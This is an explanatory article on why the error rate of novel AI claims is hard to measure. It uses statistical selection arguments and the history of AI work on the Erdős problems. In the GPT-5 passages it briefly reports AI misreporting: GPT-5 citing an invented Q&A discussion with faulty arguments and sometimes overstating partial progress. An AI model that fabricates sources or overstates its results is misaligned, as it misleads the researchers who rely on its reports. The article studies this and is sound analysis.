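# Why the error rate of novel AI claims is hard to measure

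## What the error rate of novel claims is, and how selection changes it

The error rate of novel AI claims is the share of those claims that are wrong. A claim is novel if it asserts something absent from the known record, such as a proof of an open mathematical problem, a report of a software flaw that nobody has filed before, or a scientific finding that no paper contains. AI systems now produce all of these. The error rate matters to people who receive such claims because it determines how much checking a claim deserves before anyone builds on it.

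Measuring the error rate is routine for questions with known answers. A tester asks a few hundred of them, compares the outputs with an answer key and counts the errors. Novel claims have no answer key, so someone has to work through each proof or repeat each experiment, which is slow. Before that, someone has to find out which claims exist, which may be impossible when a system's owner chooses what to publish. The recipient of a claim wants a base rate, meaning the error rate in a specified population of claims, before anything is known about the particular claim. Much of the difficulty is in specifying that population.

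The error rate among claims also differs from the success rate per problem, which is the share of the problems given to a system that it correctly solves. The two differ because a system may decline to answer some problems. A system that answers only five of 100 problems and gets all five right has a success rate of 5% and an error rate of zero. One that answers all 100 and gets half of them right has a higher success rate, 50%, but its error rate is also 50%.

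### Four denominators

An error rate for AI claims can have at least four denominators: the number of problems posed, attempts made, claims put forward or claims checked. In an invented example, a laboratory gives a system 100 open problems and lets it try some of them several times, for a total of 250 attempts. Most attempts produce nothing worth showing, but the system puts forward 40 solutions, each to a different problem. Referees have time to check 25 of them, and they accept 10 and reject 15.

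| Denominator | Count | The ten accepted solutions as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems posed | 100 | 10% |
| Attempts made | 250 | 4% |
| Claims put forward | 40 | 25% |
| Claims checked | 25 | 40% |

A press officer could truthfully report any of these figures. Only the claims put forward and the claims checked are relevant to the error rate, because an attempt that produced no claim cannot be wrong. The error rate is 60% among the 25 checked claims. The rate among all 40 claims is not yet known because 15 have no verdict. For the same reason, the 10%, 4% and 25% in the table are minimums.

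Real counts vary in the same way, sometimes within a single result. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an AI agent that other researchers ran on 353 formal statements taken from problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent resolved nine statements, which belonged to seven problems, and it resolved four of those problems unambiguously, so nine, seven and four are all correct counts of what it did.

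Automated research systems make far more attempts for each claim they report. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that needed about ten generated ideas to get one that worked. It also cites a larger project, DeepScientist, in which about 5,000 ideas led to 21 genuine innovations, a rate of 0.4%. Readers who see only those 21 can't tell how many ideas were tried.

### What one verified success establishes

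If a company announces that its model has proved an open conjecture, and experts find the proof sound, this shows that the model can produce such a proof, but not how often its claimed proofs are correct. Mathematicians call an argument of this kind an existence proof. Pointing to the number two proves that an even prime exists, but it doesn't show that even primes are common, since two is the only one.

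In *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch AI applies the term to the best AI results in mathematics so far. Its example is the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI accepts such results as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions, but says it is hard to tell how common they are among problems of significant interest.

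If a system succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and its owner makes *N* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A system that succeeds 95% of the time has a 95% chance of producing a success in a single attempt. A system that succeeds 1% of the time has the same chance in 300 attempts, and one that succeeds 0.1% of the time has it in 3,000. All three owners are equally likely to have a success to announce, and readers can't distinguish the systems without knowing *N*. Owners usually keep *N* private because, as Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator".

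Even knowing *N* would not be enough to determine the error rate. Suppose the 300 attempts yielded exactly one correct proof. If the system admitted finding nothing in the other 299, the error rate among its claims is zero. If it confidently presented a false proof in each of them, the error rate is 99.7%. The success rate is the same in both cases. A notorious blunder proves that the system can be wrong, but nobody can compute an error rate from it either.

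### Three ways a claim can fail

A claim can be wrong in different ways, which different people find by different means. The most obvious is that the claim is false, as when a proof has a step that does not follow, a reported software flaw does not exist, or an effect disappears when somebody repeats the experiment.

A claim can also be true but already known. This is usually called rediscovery, and whether it counts as an error depends on what the claimant asserted. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column of the website that tracks them, mostly through an enhanced form of literature search. Finding an old solution this way is useful and is not an error unless someone presents it as a new proof, in which case the claim of novelty is false even if the mathematics is sound.

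A claim can also be correct but answer a question that nobody asked. This happens even with formal proofs, which are written in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. The program confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot confirm that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. A mismatch is called a misformalization. A milder version of the problem occurs when the original wording is ambiguous. One of the Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom discuss depends on the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The AI agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third.

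The error rate depends on which of these defects a referee counts. Of the 25 checked claims, 15 were rejected. If six of those were false, five were rediscoveries and four answered another question, a referee who counts only false claims would report an error rate of 24%. Including the rediscoveries would raise it to 44%, and including the misread questions would raise it to 60%. The measured rate for a fixed set of claims can also rise over time, because some defects take longer to find. A program can check a formal proof as soon as it exists, but an older paper with the same theorem may turn up a year later.

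### The selection formula

The public sees only some of the claims that AI systems make, and right and wrong claims rarely have the same chance of getting through. The selection ratio is the probability that a wrong claim enters a given record divided by the probability that a correct one does. It changes the error rate by a simple rule.

odds of error in the record = true odds of error × selection ratio

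The odds of error are the number of wrong claims divided by the number of correct ones. If a fraction *a* of the wrong claims and a fraction *b* of the correct claims enter the record, the odds of error in the record are the true odds multiplied by *a*/*b*, because the number of wrong claims is multiplied by *a* and the number of correct claims by *b*. This is Bayes' theorem in odds form.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 700 are wrong, so the true error rate is 70% and the true odds of error are 700 to 300, or 2.33. A laboratory reviews its system's output and announces 30% of the correct claims and 3% of the wrong ones. A website that collects AI blunders picks up 10% of the wrong claims and 1% of the correct ones, which it hastily mistakes for blunders. No claim appears in both places.

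| Record | Correct | Wrong | Selection ratio | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | 300 | 700 | 1 | 70% |
| Announcements | 90 | 21 | 0.1 | 19% |
| Blunder website | 3 | 70 | 10 | 96% |
| Both records together | 93 | 91 | 0.42 | 49% |

People who read the announcements conclude that the system is right four times out of five, while people who read the website conclude that it is almost never right. Both groups have read their source correctly, but neither group's estimate is near 70%.

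Pooling the two records still favours correct claims, even though one record favours correct claims tenfold and the other favours wrong claims tenfold (last row of the table). The biases don't cancel because pooling adds the records' contents instead of multiplying their ratios. A correct claim has a 31% chance of appearing in the pool (30% plus 1%) and a wrong claim has a 13% chance (3% plus 10%), so a wrong claim is 0.42 times as likely to appear as a correct one. The announcements' bias outweighs the other record's because the announcements capture more claims. The other 816 claims appear in neither record, and three quarters of them are wrong.

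The pool would give the right error rate if the website were three times as thorough, picking up 30% of the wrong claims and 3% of the correct ones. Every claim, wrong or correct, would then have a 33% chance of appearing in the pool, which would hold 231 wrong claims and 99 correct ones, an error rate of 70%. The website's own error rate would still be 96%. It would list 219 claims instead of 73, but readers would have no way to tell which of those numbers makes the pool's error rate accurate.

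Anyone who knew the selection ratio could calculate the true odds of error by dividing the odds in the record by that ratio. The announcements in the example have odds of error of 21 to 90, which are consistent with very different true error rates. If correct and wrong claims were equally likely to be announced, the true rate would be the visible 19%. If correct claims were three times more likely to be announced, it would be 41%. At ten times it would be 70%, and at thirty times 88%.

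Selection changes the error rate only when one kind of claim is more likely to be announced than another. If the laboratory had announced half as many claims of each kind, the error rate of its list would still be 19%. Similarly, Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, point out that multiplying every study's chance of publication by the same factor doesn't change the bias in scientific journals. A longer record therefore doesn't correct for selection, but only gives a more precise estimate of the distorted rate.

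### The file drawer

Statisticians met this problem in their own journals decades ago, and the worry is older than statistics. *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference* (Scargle, 1999) retells a story about Diagoras of Melos. Someone tried to convince him that the gods intervene by showing him portraits that rescued Greek sailors had hung in a temple. Diagoras asked where the portraits of the drowned were.

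*The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) gave this kind of selection its modern name. A conventional significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. If 1,000 teams test effects that do not exist, about 50 will get a significant result by chance. In the extreme case that Rosenthal describes, journals publish those 50 studies and the other 950 stay in file drawers. Selection then raises the error rate from about 5% across all the studies to 100% among the published ones.

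Selection here favours wrong results, whereas in the earlier laboratory example it favoured correct ones, because the selection criteria differ. Reviewers who test a claim for correctness before release lower the selection ratio, and they can lower it a lot if the check is easy and conclusive. Editors who look for striking effects raise the ratio, because luck also produces striking effects.

Rosenthal also proposed a way to estimate how much unpublished studies could distort the evidence. A reviewer calculates how many unpublished studies, averaging no effect, would make the combined evidence lose its statistical significance. If the number is implausibly large, the finding is considered safe. Scargle objects that the unpublished studies do not average zero, because the ones that found an effect by chance have been published. His example uses the same 1,000 studies of a nonexistent effect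 and expresses each result as a Z-score, its distance from zero in standard deviations. The 50 published studies average 2.06, which gives combined odds against chance of about 10^48 to one. The 950 unpublished studies average only −0.11, but together they cancel the 50 published results exactly. So 19 unpublished studies for each published one are enough to produce the finding from noise. Rosenthal's calculation puts the figure at about 78, so a researcher who trusted it would call the finding robust.

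Scargle doubts that anyone can learn the true pattern of selection. He counts fourteen steps between carrying out a study and having its data used in a combined analysis, including writing the paper, submitting it, passing peer review and being found in a literature search. At each step, a human decision may depend on the result. Small preferences compound, so if correct claims were 1.5 times as likely as wrong ones to pass each of five such steps, they would be more than seven times as likely to pass all five.

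Andrews and Kasy are more hopeful that selection can be measured, provided someone has systematically replicated the published studies. Without selection, an original result of 3 followed by a replication of 1 should be as common as an original of 1 followed by a replication of 3, because both results are drawn from the same source. If the published record contains many more pairs of the first kind, journals must prefer to publish 3s, and the size of the imbalance indicates how strong that preference is. Applied to replication projects in experimental economics and psychology, the method suggests that significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones. This figure can't be applied directly to AI claims, because it compares significant with insignificant results rather than correct with incorrect ones. It does show that selection ratios can be far from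 1 in ordinary academic publishing, even without commercial marketing.

The method has limited use for AI proofs because it depends on noise that makes a repeated measurement come out differently, and a proof's validity does not change when a second referee rereads it. Estimating the selection ratio for proofs therefore requires knowledge of the full set of claims, including those that were never made public.

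### Bounds when some claims are unchecked

Sometimes the full set of claims is known but some verdicts are missing. In the invented system with 40 claims, referees rejected 15, accepted 10 and never reached the other 15. The error rate is 37.5% (15 of 40) if all the unchecked claims are correct, and 75% (30 of 40) if they are all wrong. The true error rate among the 40 lies in this range, regardless of why referees didn't check the rest. The width of the range always equals the unchecked share, here 15 of 40.

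Economists call these worst-case bounds. They are part of partial identification, the study of what data can establish about a quantity without determining its exact value. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, derived the bounds for incomplete data and applied them to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985 but could find only 64 of them six months later, of whom 21 had a home. The usual method would have assumed that the missing men resembled those who were found, giving an estimate of about 33%. Manski made no assumption about them and reported that between 20% and 59% of the 106 men had found a home.

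Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, credit Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey with using the same bounds in 1954, in a study of the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour, and regret that later researchers did not pursue the idea. In their own example, a national survey had set out to follow 6,812 young Americans, and 18.4% of them had no recorded employment status in 1991, so the share in work could have been anywhere from about 64% to 82%. Sampling error shifted each end of that range by little more than one percentage point. Nearly all of the uncertainty came from the missing answers, and interviewing ten times as many people with the same rate of nonresponse would not have reduced it.

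Getting a single figure from the range of 37.5% to 75% requires an assumption. Assuming that unchecked claims are wrong as often as checked ones gives 60% for the 40 claims. That assumption may well be false, because referees may start with short proofs, submissions from people they trust, or results that look suspicious, and then the checked claims are not a fair sample. Medical statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, proposes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which states that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. A weaker assumption can still narrow the range. If it is reasonable to suppose that unchecked claims are wrong at least as often as checked ones, for instance because their submitters could not vouch for them, the range shrinks to 60% to 75%.

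Calculating bounds on the error rate requires knowing how many claims lack a verdict. Andrews and Kasy distinguish censoring, where an observer knows that unpublished studies exist but cannot see their results, from truncation, where the observer sees only the published studies and does not know how many others there were. In the earlier example, 184 of 1,000 claims had surfaced, and 91 of those were wrong. An observer who knows the total can say that between 9% and 91% of all the claims are wrong. This range is too wide to be a good estimate, but it is valid and contains the true rate of 70%. An observer who knows only about the 184 cannot calculate the unchecked share, so the bounds widen to 0% and 100%.

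When the complete list of claims exists, checking a random sample is better than relying on any assumption about the unchecked claims. If the referees had drawn their 25 claims at random from the 40, the 60% would be an unbiased estimate for all 40, with ordinary sampling error.

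## AI and the Erdős problems: what the public record shows

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of problems in his papers and letters. He often offered money for a solution, from $10 or $25 for a minor problem to thousands of dollars for one he thought important. Most are in number theory and combinatorics, and they range from passing curiosities to central problems of those fields. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, nobody had gathered them in one place until Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began a list in early 2023. He made it for his own use and put it online so that he could reach it from anywhere.

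A public list of hundreds of unsolved problems has become a convenient test for AI systems. Both large companies and hobbyists with a chatbot subscription have worked through it. Bloom told Quanta Magazine he was surprised that, before May 2026, most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models. Attempts are hard to count because they are scattered among people who have no duty to report them.

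### What "open" means on Bloom's website

Each problem on the site has a status, roughly either "open" or "solved". In a disclaimer on the problem pages, Bloom explains that the status reflects his current belief and that literature he is unaware of may already solve the problem. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies by OpenAI staff and outside scientists, defines "open" as roughly meaning that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it.

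Such searches fail easily. Mehtaab Sawhney, one of the paper's co-authors, spent time on problem 490 as a graduate student and told fellow students it was a beautiful problem. He later found that a 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős" had already solved it.

A change from "open" to "solved" therefore records when somebody noticed a solution, which may be decades after it was written. Bloom's site made 111 such changes during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, and some of those problems had been solved years earlier. AI tools assisted with roughly 100 changes between October 2025 and February 2026, and most of these also recorded solutions that already existed. Scientific American identified "at least two cases" in which a language model had produced an original, valid proof of a never-solved problem with little human input. Counting all 100 as problems that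 AI had solved by itself would overstate the number by a factor of up to fifty.

The list also keeps growing. At the end of October 2025 it held 1,105 problems, of which 685 were open. By August 2026 the number of solved problems had risen by 145, but the number of open ones had fallen by only 33, because the list had gained 112 problems. Bloom no longer judges every status alone. In February 2026 he told Stephan, Dillies and colleagues (2026), in a chat forum for users of the Lean proof language, that the site now takes the status from a shared wiki that others can update, while he still sets the red or green colour by hand.

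### The ten problems of October 2025

In October 2025, Sawhney was browsing the site and thought problem 339 looked too approachable to be open. The problem takes a set of whole numbers for which every sufficiently large integer is a sum of at most *r* members, and asks whether the sums of exactly *r* different members make up a positive proportion of the integers. Erdős and Ronald Graham had raised it in a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, so a person looking for a solution would have had a lot to read. Sawhney gave a screenshot of the problem to GPT-5 Pro, then OpenAI's strongest public model, and it found a published solution on the first query.

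eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) sets out what followed. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had just "solved" problem 339 by realizing that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. The quotation marks around "solved" were his. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI who had extended the search with Sawhney, then reported solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, passed the news on in stronger words: GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and all of them had been open for decades.

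Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found solutions in papers he personally had not known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post. According to The Decoder, most of the other posts also disappeared and the researchers admitted their mistake.

Bubeck and colleagues described the work a month later. For every problem with the status "open", they had told GPT-5 to search for a solution despite the label and otherwise report any noteworthy partial progress. Much of this ran automatically, and GPT-5 also filtered the responses. The search turned up published solutions to ten problems, noteworthy partial results on ten others (Sellke's post had said eleven), and a correction to a misprint in one problem's statement. About 700 problems were listed as open at the time, so the search found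 complete solutions for about 1.4% of them.

These results were hard to find. The solution to problem 1043 is in a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. The paper that settles problem 515 does not mention Erdős or his question, and it proves a more general statement in different vocabulary. For problem 750, GPT-5 found a related theorem and supplied the short argument needed to turn it into partial progress. Bubeck and colleagues saw no case in which the model falsely claimed to have found a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

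The error rate in this episode is 0% if one counts GPT-5's claims and 100% if one counts Weil's claims about its work. GPT-5 put forward published solutions to ten problems, and all ten were real. Weil described the same ten results as solutions to previously unsolved problems, and this claim of novelty was false in every case.

Most of the press did not distinguish between these. Weil's post had presented the search as a breakthrough, and within days people were calling it a failure of the technology. Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*, wrote that the breakthrough had turned out to be "bogus" and that ChatGPT seemed to have copied someone else's homework. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, called it an "embarrassing blunder" and wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet. eWeek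 and The Decoder added that the literature search had worked and was useful, but people remembered the blunder. When OpenAI announced a real disproof of an Erdős conjecture in May 2026, TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, reminded readers of Weil's post from seven months earlier.

About 700 queries produced ten correct references, but neither a count of AI successes nor a count of AI failures would have recorded that. The first could have gone up by ten that October, and the second by one a few days later.

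### Rediscoveries that nobody intended

In the October search, the model's task was to find old papers. A rediscovery is harder to notice when a system presents an old argument as its own. Bubeck and colleagues include a cautionary example from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 about the smallest number of checks, for *n* vertices, in a certain kind of error-correcting code. The model at first kept answering that the number was about *n*, citing a series of faulty arguments and an invented discussion on a question-and-answer site. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant and correct proof that at least *n*/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. The two researchers found a matching construction themselves and thought they had settled the question.

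They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his. GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper at once when given a new query worded as a search. A referee who checked only the logic would have rejected the earlier arguments but accepted the final proof.

In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no language model had fully autonomously resolved an Erdős problem before. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had already resolved problem 333 in a 1977 paper. Barreto said that he had "fallen for this twice" and asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder.

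On 4 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier one. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof had minor errors. Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, repaired them while translating the argument into Lean, so the final version is formally verified. Anyone measuring the error rate has to decide whether to count this as one correct claim or as a wrong claim followed by a correct one.

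The pair noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was open, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. Such prompts probably also lead the model to claim more wrong solutions. If so, the error rate depends on the prompt as well as the model, and two people using the same model could report quite different rates.

### Tao's caveats

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, keeps a wiki page on AI contributions to the Erdős problems. By January 2026 it listed enough successes that he added warnings about how to read them, which The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarizes. The hardest problems are "several orders of magnitude" more difficult than the easiest, and no mathematician has seriously worked on many of the easy ones. When an AI system solves a problem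 that Erdős posed 50 years ago, it is more likely that nobody had tried the problem than that it had resisted 50 years of effort. Nobody has searched the literature on a problem that nobody studied, so solutions to the easy problems are probably the most likely to turn out to be already published.

Tao also noticed that the more of the work the AI had done, the simpler the solution tended to be. On harder problems, people set out the strategy and the model handled particular calculations or pieces of the proof. Tao thinks this is partly a selection effect, so the pattern alone doesn't show that AI can manage only easy problems on its own. An automated system can run through hundreds of obscure problems with little effort, and obscure problems often have straightforward solutions. A mathematician who spends a week working with a model is likely to choose a problem that people care about. The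 two approaches would therefore produce different lists of solved problems even if they were equally capable.

The wiki also warns against inferring a success rate from the list, because people rarely report failures. Tao (2026) expanded on this point in a post of 17 January and returned to it in his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. Users have little incentive to report that a tool made no progress, and such reports are less likely to spread. The two effects compound, as the steps in Scargle's chain do.

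### A database that includes failures

Tao's post recommended a website that tries to fix this, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, which documents language models' attempts on open problems whether or not they succeed. Paata Ivanisvili, who had the idea, runs it with Mehmet Mars Seven. The problems come from Bloom's list and from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for professional mathematicians. Most of the early attempts used GPT-5.2 Pro. Anyone can contribute, but the site accepts only attempts by the most advanced models, such as Gemini Deep Think, Opus 4.5 and the GPT models.

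Tao estimated from this database that the success rate on the Erdős problems was "a percentage point or two", which is six to twelve problems out of 600. He added that with over 600 problems open, this would still be an impressively large set of contributions, though nearly all at the easy end.

The percentage rests on Tao's reading of the entries in January 2026, because the site's introduction gives no total of attempts or successes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* nevertheless reported it as what the database shows. The other Decoder article reports Tao's estimate that 1–2% of the open problems are simple enough for current tools to solve with minimal human help. That estimate could be true even if a typical attempt on one of those problems fails, in which case the success rate per attempt would be lower than 1–2%.

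The word "solved" needs care on this site too, because it means only that a model produced output claiming to solve the problem. Community reviewers judge the claim separately, using a set of labels that correspond fairly well to the different ways a claim can fail.

| Review label | What it would mean for an error count |
| --- | --- |
| Incorrect | The claim contains a mistake or invalid reasoning |
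| Technicality | The argument fits the wording but misses the intended problem |
| Known | The result is already in the literature |
| Trivial | The result follows at once from known remarks or standard results |
| Partial | There is some progress, but far from a full solution |
| Accepted | The claim is correct, and the reviewer gives a citation |
| Plausible, flagged, unreviewed | There is no verdict yet |

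With complete labels, this would be nearly enough to measure the error rate. But contributors choose which attempts to submit, and the habits Tao describes may persist among them. If they hold back failures, the true success rate is below 1–2%. Missing reviews could have the opposite effect, since some of the claims without a verdict may be correct.

Even an exact success rate would not be enough to calculate the error rate among claims, which also depends on how many failed attempts still led to a claim. Neither Tao nor the site's introduction gives that number.

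### A census of 32,944 mathematics submissions

The largest count of AI-assisted mathematics so far is *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026), which covers all 32,944 mathematics submissions to arXiv, the field's main preprint server, between 1 March and 20 August 2026. Authors disclosed using AI in 3,575 of them. In 1,712 of these the use was substantive, meaning AI helped with the mathematics itself, for example by constructing or formalizing a proof. Papers with substantive use rose from 1.4% of submissions in March to 14% in August.

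The 1,712 papers yielded 717 records of named open problems. Of these, 510 (71%) are labeled fully resolved, 329 by a proof and 181 by a disproof. Another 93 are labeled partly resolved, 103 still open and 11 unclear.

The language model GPT-5.6 Terra assigned the labels. It read the text of each paper and filled in a questionnaire, and it had to support its answers about AI use with verbatim quotations. Its task was to extract what the authors had written, and it did not examine the proofs. Jin and colleagues state that the labels do not independently verify the results, and that a paper in the "resolved" group may later turn out to contain an error or repeat earlier work.

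The categories are loose. The list of the 50 oldest problems with a full resolution includes the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948, and Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, which dates from the 1950s. In both cases the researchers used Aristotle, the formal-proof tool, so their papers presumably translate known proofs into Lean, which is worthwhile but doesn't resolve an open problem. The sum-product conjecture appears twice because two papers report disproving it, and a single paper on primitive sets accounts for three entries. The 510 records therefore cover fewer than 510 distinct problems, and mathematicians had already solved some of those before AI was used.

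### How 71% and 1–2% can both be right

The two percentages have different denominators. Tao's is a share of attempts, including those that produced nothing, while the census's is a share of papers, which mathematicians usually write after they have found something. In a hypothetical example, people give 10,000 open problems to AI systems, which solve 200 of them, or 2%. The users write papers on 150 of the solved problems and 61 of the unsolved ones, perhaps because they made partial progress on those. A census of these papers would find 211 open problems and report that 71% of them were resolved.

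The odds of success are 510 to 207, or about 2.5, in the census and 2 to 98, or about 0.02, at a success rate of 2%. If both figures described the same attempts, the selection formula implies that a solved problem would have to be about 120 times as likely as an unsolved one to appear in a paper, or about 240 times at a success rate of 1%. Both ratios are well above the factor of 30 that Andrews and Kasy found for significant results in journals. But a journal article about an insignificant effect still has data to report, whereas a paper about a chatbot that failed to prove a conjecture would usually have nothing to report.

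The real filter may be weaker, because the two figures describe different attempts. In January, the database consisted mostly of attempts with GPT-5.2 Pro, while many authors in the census used later models such as GPT-5.6, and many did part of the work themselves. The problems also differ. Of the 329 records with a known year of origin, 36 concern questions from 2026, which people have had little time to attempt. Stronger models, expert help and easier questions would each raise the success rate before anyone decided what to publish. The data can't separate these effects from selective reporting.

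Subtracting 71% from 100% does not give an error rate either, because the remaining 29% are mostly problems that the authors describe as open or only partly resolved, and calling an open problem open is not an error. An error rate would depend on how many of the 510 claimed full resolutions are wrong. The census contains no verdict on any of them, so the figure would be 71% whether those proofs were all sound or all false.

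Outside evidence rules out the second extreme. The 510 include OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which nine mathematicians vouched for in a companion paper. Few claims get such attention. Bloom complained to Quanta Magazine about papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI has generated the proof, checked it and written the text, and which "no human has read". Price says he can't verify the solutions he gets. He has one chatbot check another's answer until it looks workable, and then relies on Barreto to find a mathematician willing to read it. Experts have thus mostly checked claims that somebody thought worth their time, and the error rate among those claims is a poor guide to the error rate among the rest.

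Jin and colleagues are now validating their data by hand, with more than ten volunteers filling in the same questionnaire for a sample of papers. This will show how often the language model misread what an author wrote, but it will not catch a false proof that its author described as complete.

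## Two sweeps of the Erdős list that counted every problem

Google DeepMind has twice run an AI system on a fixed set of Erdős problems and published the results for every problem, including the failures. In December 2025, the system wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and mathematicians graded them. In the second run, reported in May 2026, the system wrote its proofs in Lean, and a program checked them.

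### From 700 problems to 13 answers

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the first sweep. Between 2 and 9 December, the team ran Aletheia, its research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia's verifier, a component that checks proposed solutions written in ordinary language, marked the responses to 212 of the 700 problems as potentially correct.

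Mathematicians then graded the 212 responses in two rounds. Most first-round graders were not specialists in the problems they graded, and they worked quickly, accepting some misjudgments to shrink the pool. That left 27 candidates for specialists to examine closely. When the specialists were sure a solution was correct but unsure whether it was new, they asked outside experts. Checking one week of computer output took many people, and the paper lists 18 of its authors as mathematical contributors.

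The graders marked 12 responses as ambiguous, in some cases because the question was too open-ended to have a definite answer. Of the other 200 responses, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid only under a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend. The remaining 13 answered the question he meant to ask.

The error rate is 68.5% if only flawed arguments count as errors. But 50 of the 63 valid responses (79%) answered the wrong question, and eight of the 13 that answered the right one (62%) matched a solution already in the literature.

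| Standard for a response | Responses that meet it | Share of the 200 that fall short | Successes per 700 problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid on some reading | 63 | 68.5% | 9.0% |
| Answers the intended question | 13 | 93.5% | 1.9% |
| Also apparently new | 5 | 97.5% | 0.7% |
| Also settles the whole problem | 2 | 99% | 0.3% |

The last two rows are too harsh as error rates, because partial answers are not false and some of the known solutions came with a reference to the paper that contained them. The 12 ambiguous responses have little effect on the first row, since the flawed share of all 212 must be between 65% and 70% however they are resolved. Mistakes in the hurried first round are harder to bound, and a few of the 137 may have been correct.

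Feng and colleagues published these figures on Tao's advice. If they had announced only the 13 successes, readers would have seen a list with no wrong answers.

### How much the verifier helped

The verifier is a selection step, so the selection formula applies to it. Feng and colleagues give no verdicts on the 488 responses that it did not pass. The assumption most favorable to the verifier is that all 488 were wrong claims. The odds of a flawed argument would then have been 625 to 63 (about 9.9) before the filter and 137 to 63 (about 2.2) after it. The selection ratio would be 0.22, so a flawed solution would have been roughly a fifth as likely to pass as a valid one.

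The real filter may have been weaker. If it also rejected some valid proofs, or if some of the 488 responses admitted failure instead of claiming a proof, the ratio is closer to 1. Even in the best case, the graders received more than two flawed arguments for each valid one. However, "potentially correct" is a weaker claim than "proved", so 68.5% is the error rate among solutions that a system selected for mathematicians to check. A system might have submitted fewer solutions if it had to present each one as proved.

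### Fifty valid answers to unintended questions

The 50 misdirected solutions were often trivial, because the unintended reading made the problem easy. Most arose from terms with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's site sets conventions for such terms, but nobody had given them to Aletheia. It mixed up, for example, two operations that are both called "convolution". This part of the error rate therefore reflects the set-up as much as the model, and a longer prompt that included the conventions might have lowered it considerably.

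In other cases the problem was flawed as written. Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Feng and colleagues traced some flaws to copying errors and others to Erdős's own papers.

Problem 75 is to find an infinite graph that needs uncountably many colours but whose finite pieces all contain large sets of unconnected points. Aletheia solved it correctly by applying a theorem from 2020, and a second internal model proved a stronger version that Erdős had also asked about. The team then found essentially the same proof of the stronger version in a 1982 paper, and could not tell from the logs whether the model had rediscovered it or reproduced it. Outside experts later pointed out that the problem on the site was not the intended one, because it put no limit on the number of points in the graph.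 The site had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out this limit, though he had included it elsewhere.

### Why 13 out of 700 is not a proof-success rate

Thirteen out of 700 is 1.9%, which is within Tao's estimate of a percentage point or two. But for five of the 13 (problems 333, 591, 705, 992 and 1105), Aletheia found an existing solution in the literature. A member of this team corrected the Christmas announcement about problem 333, because Aletheia had found the 1977 paper weeks earlier.

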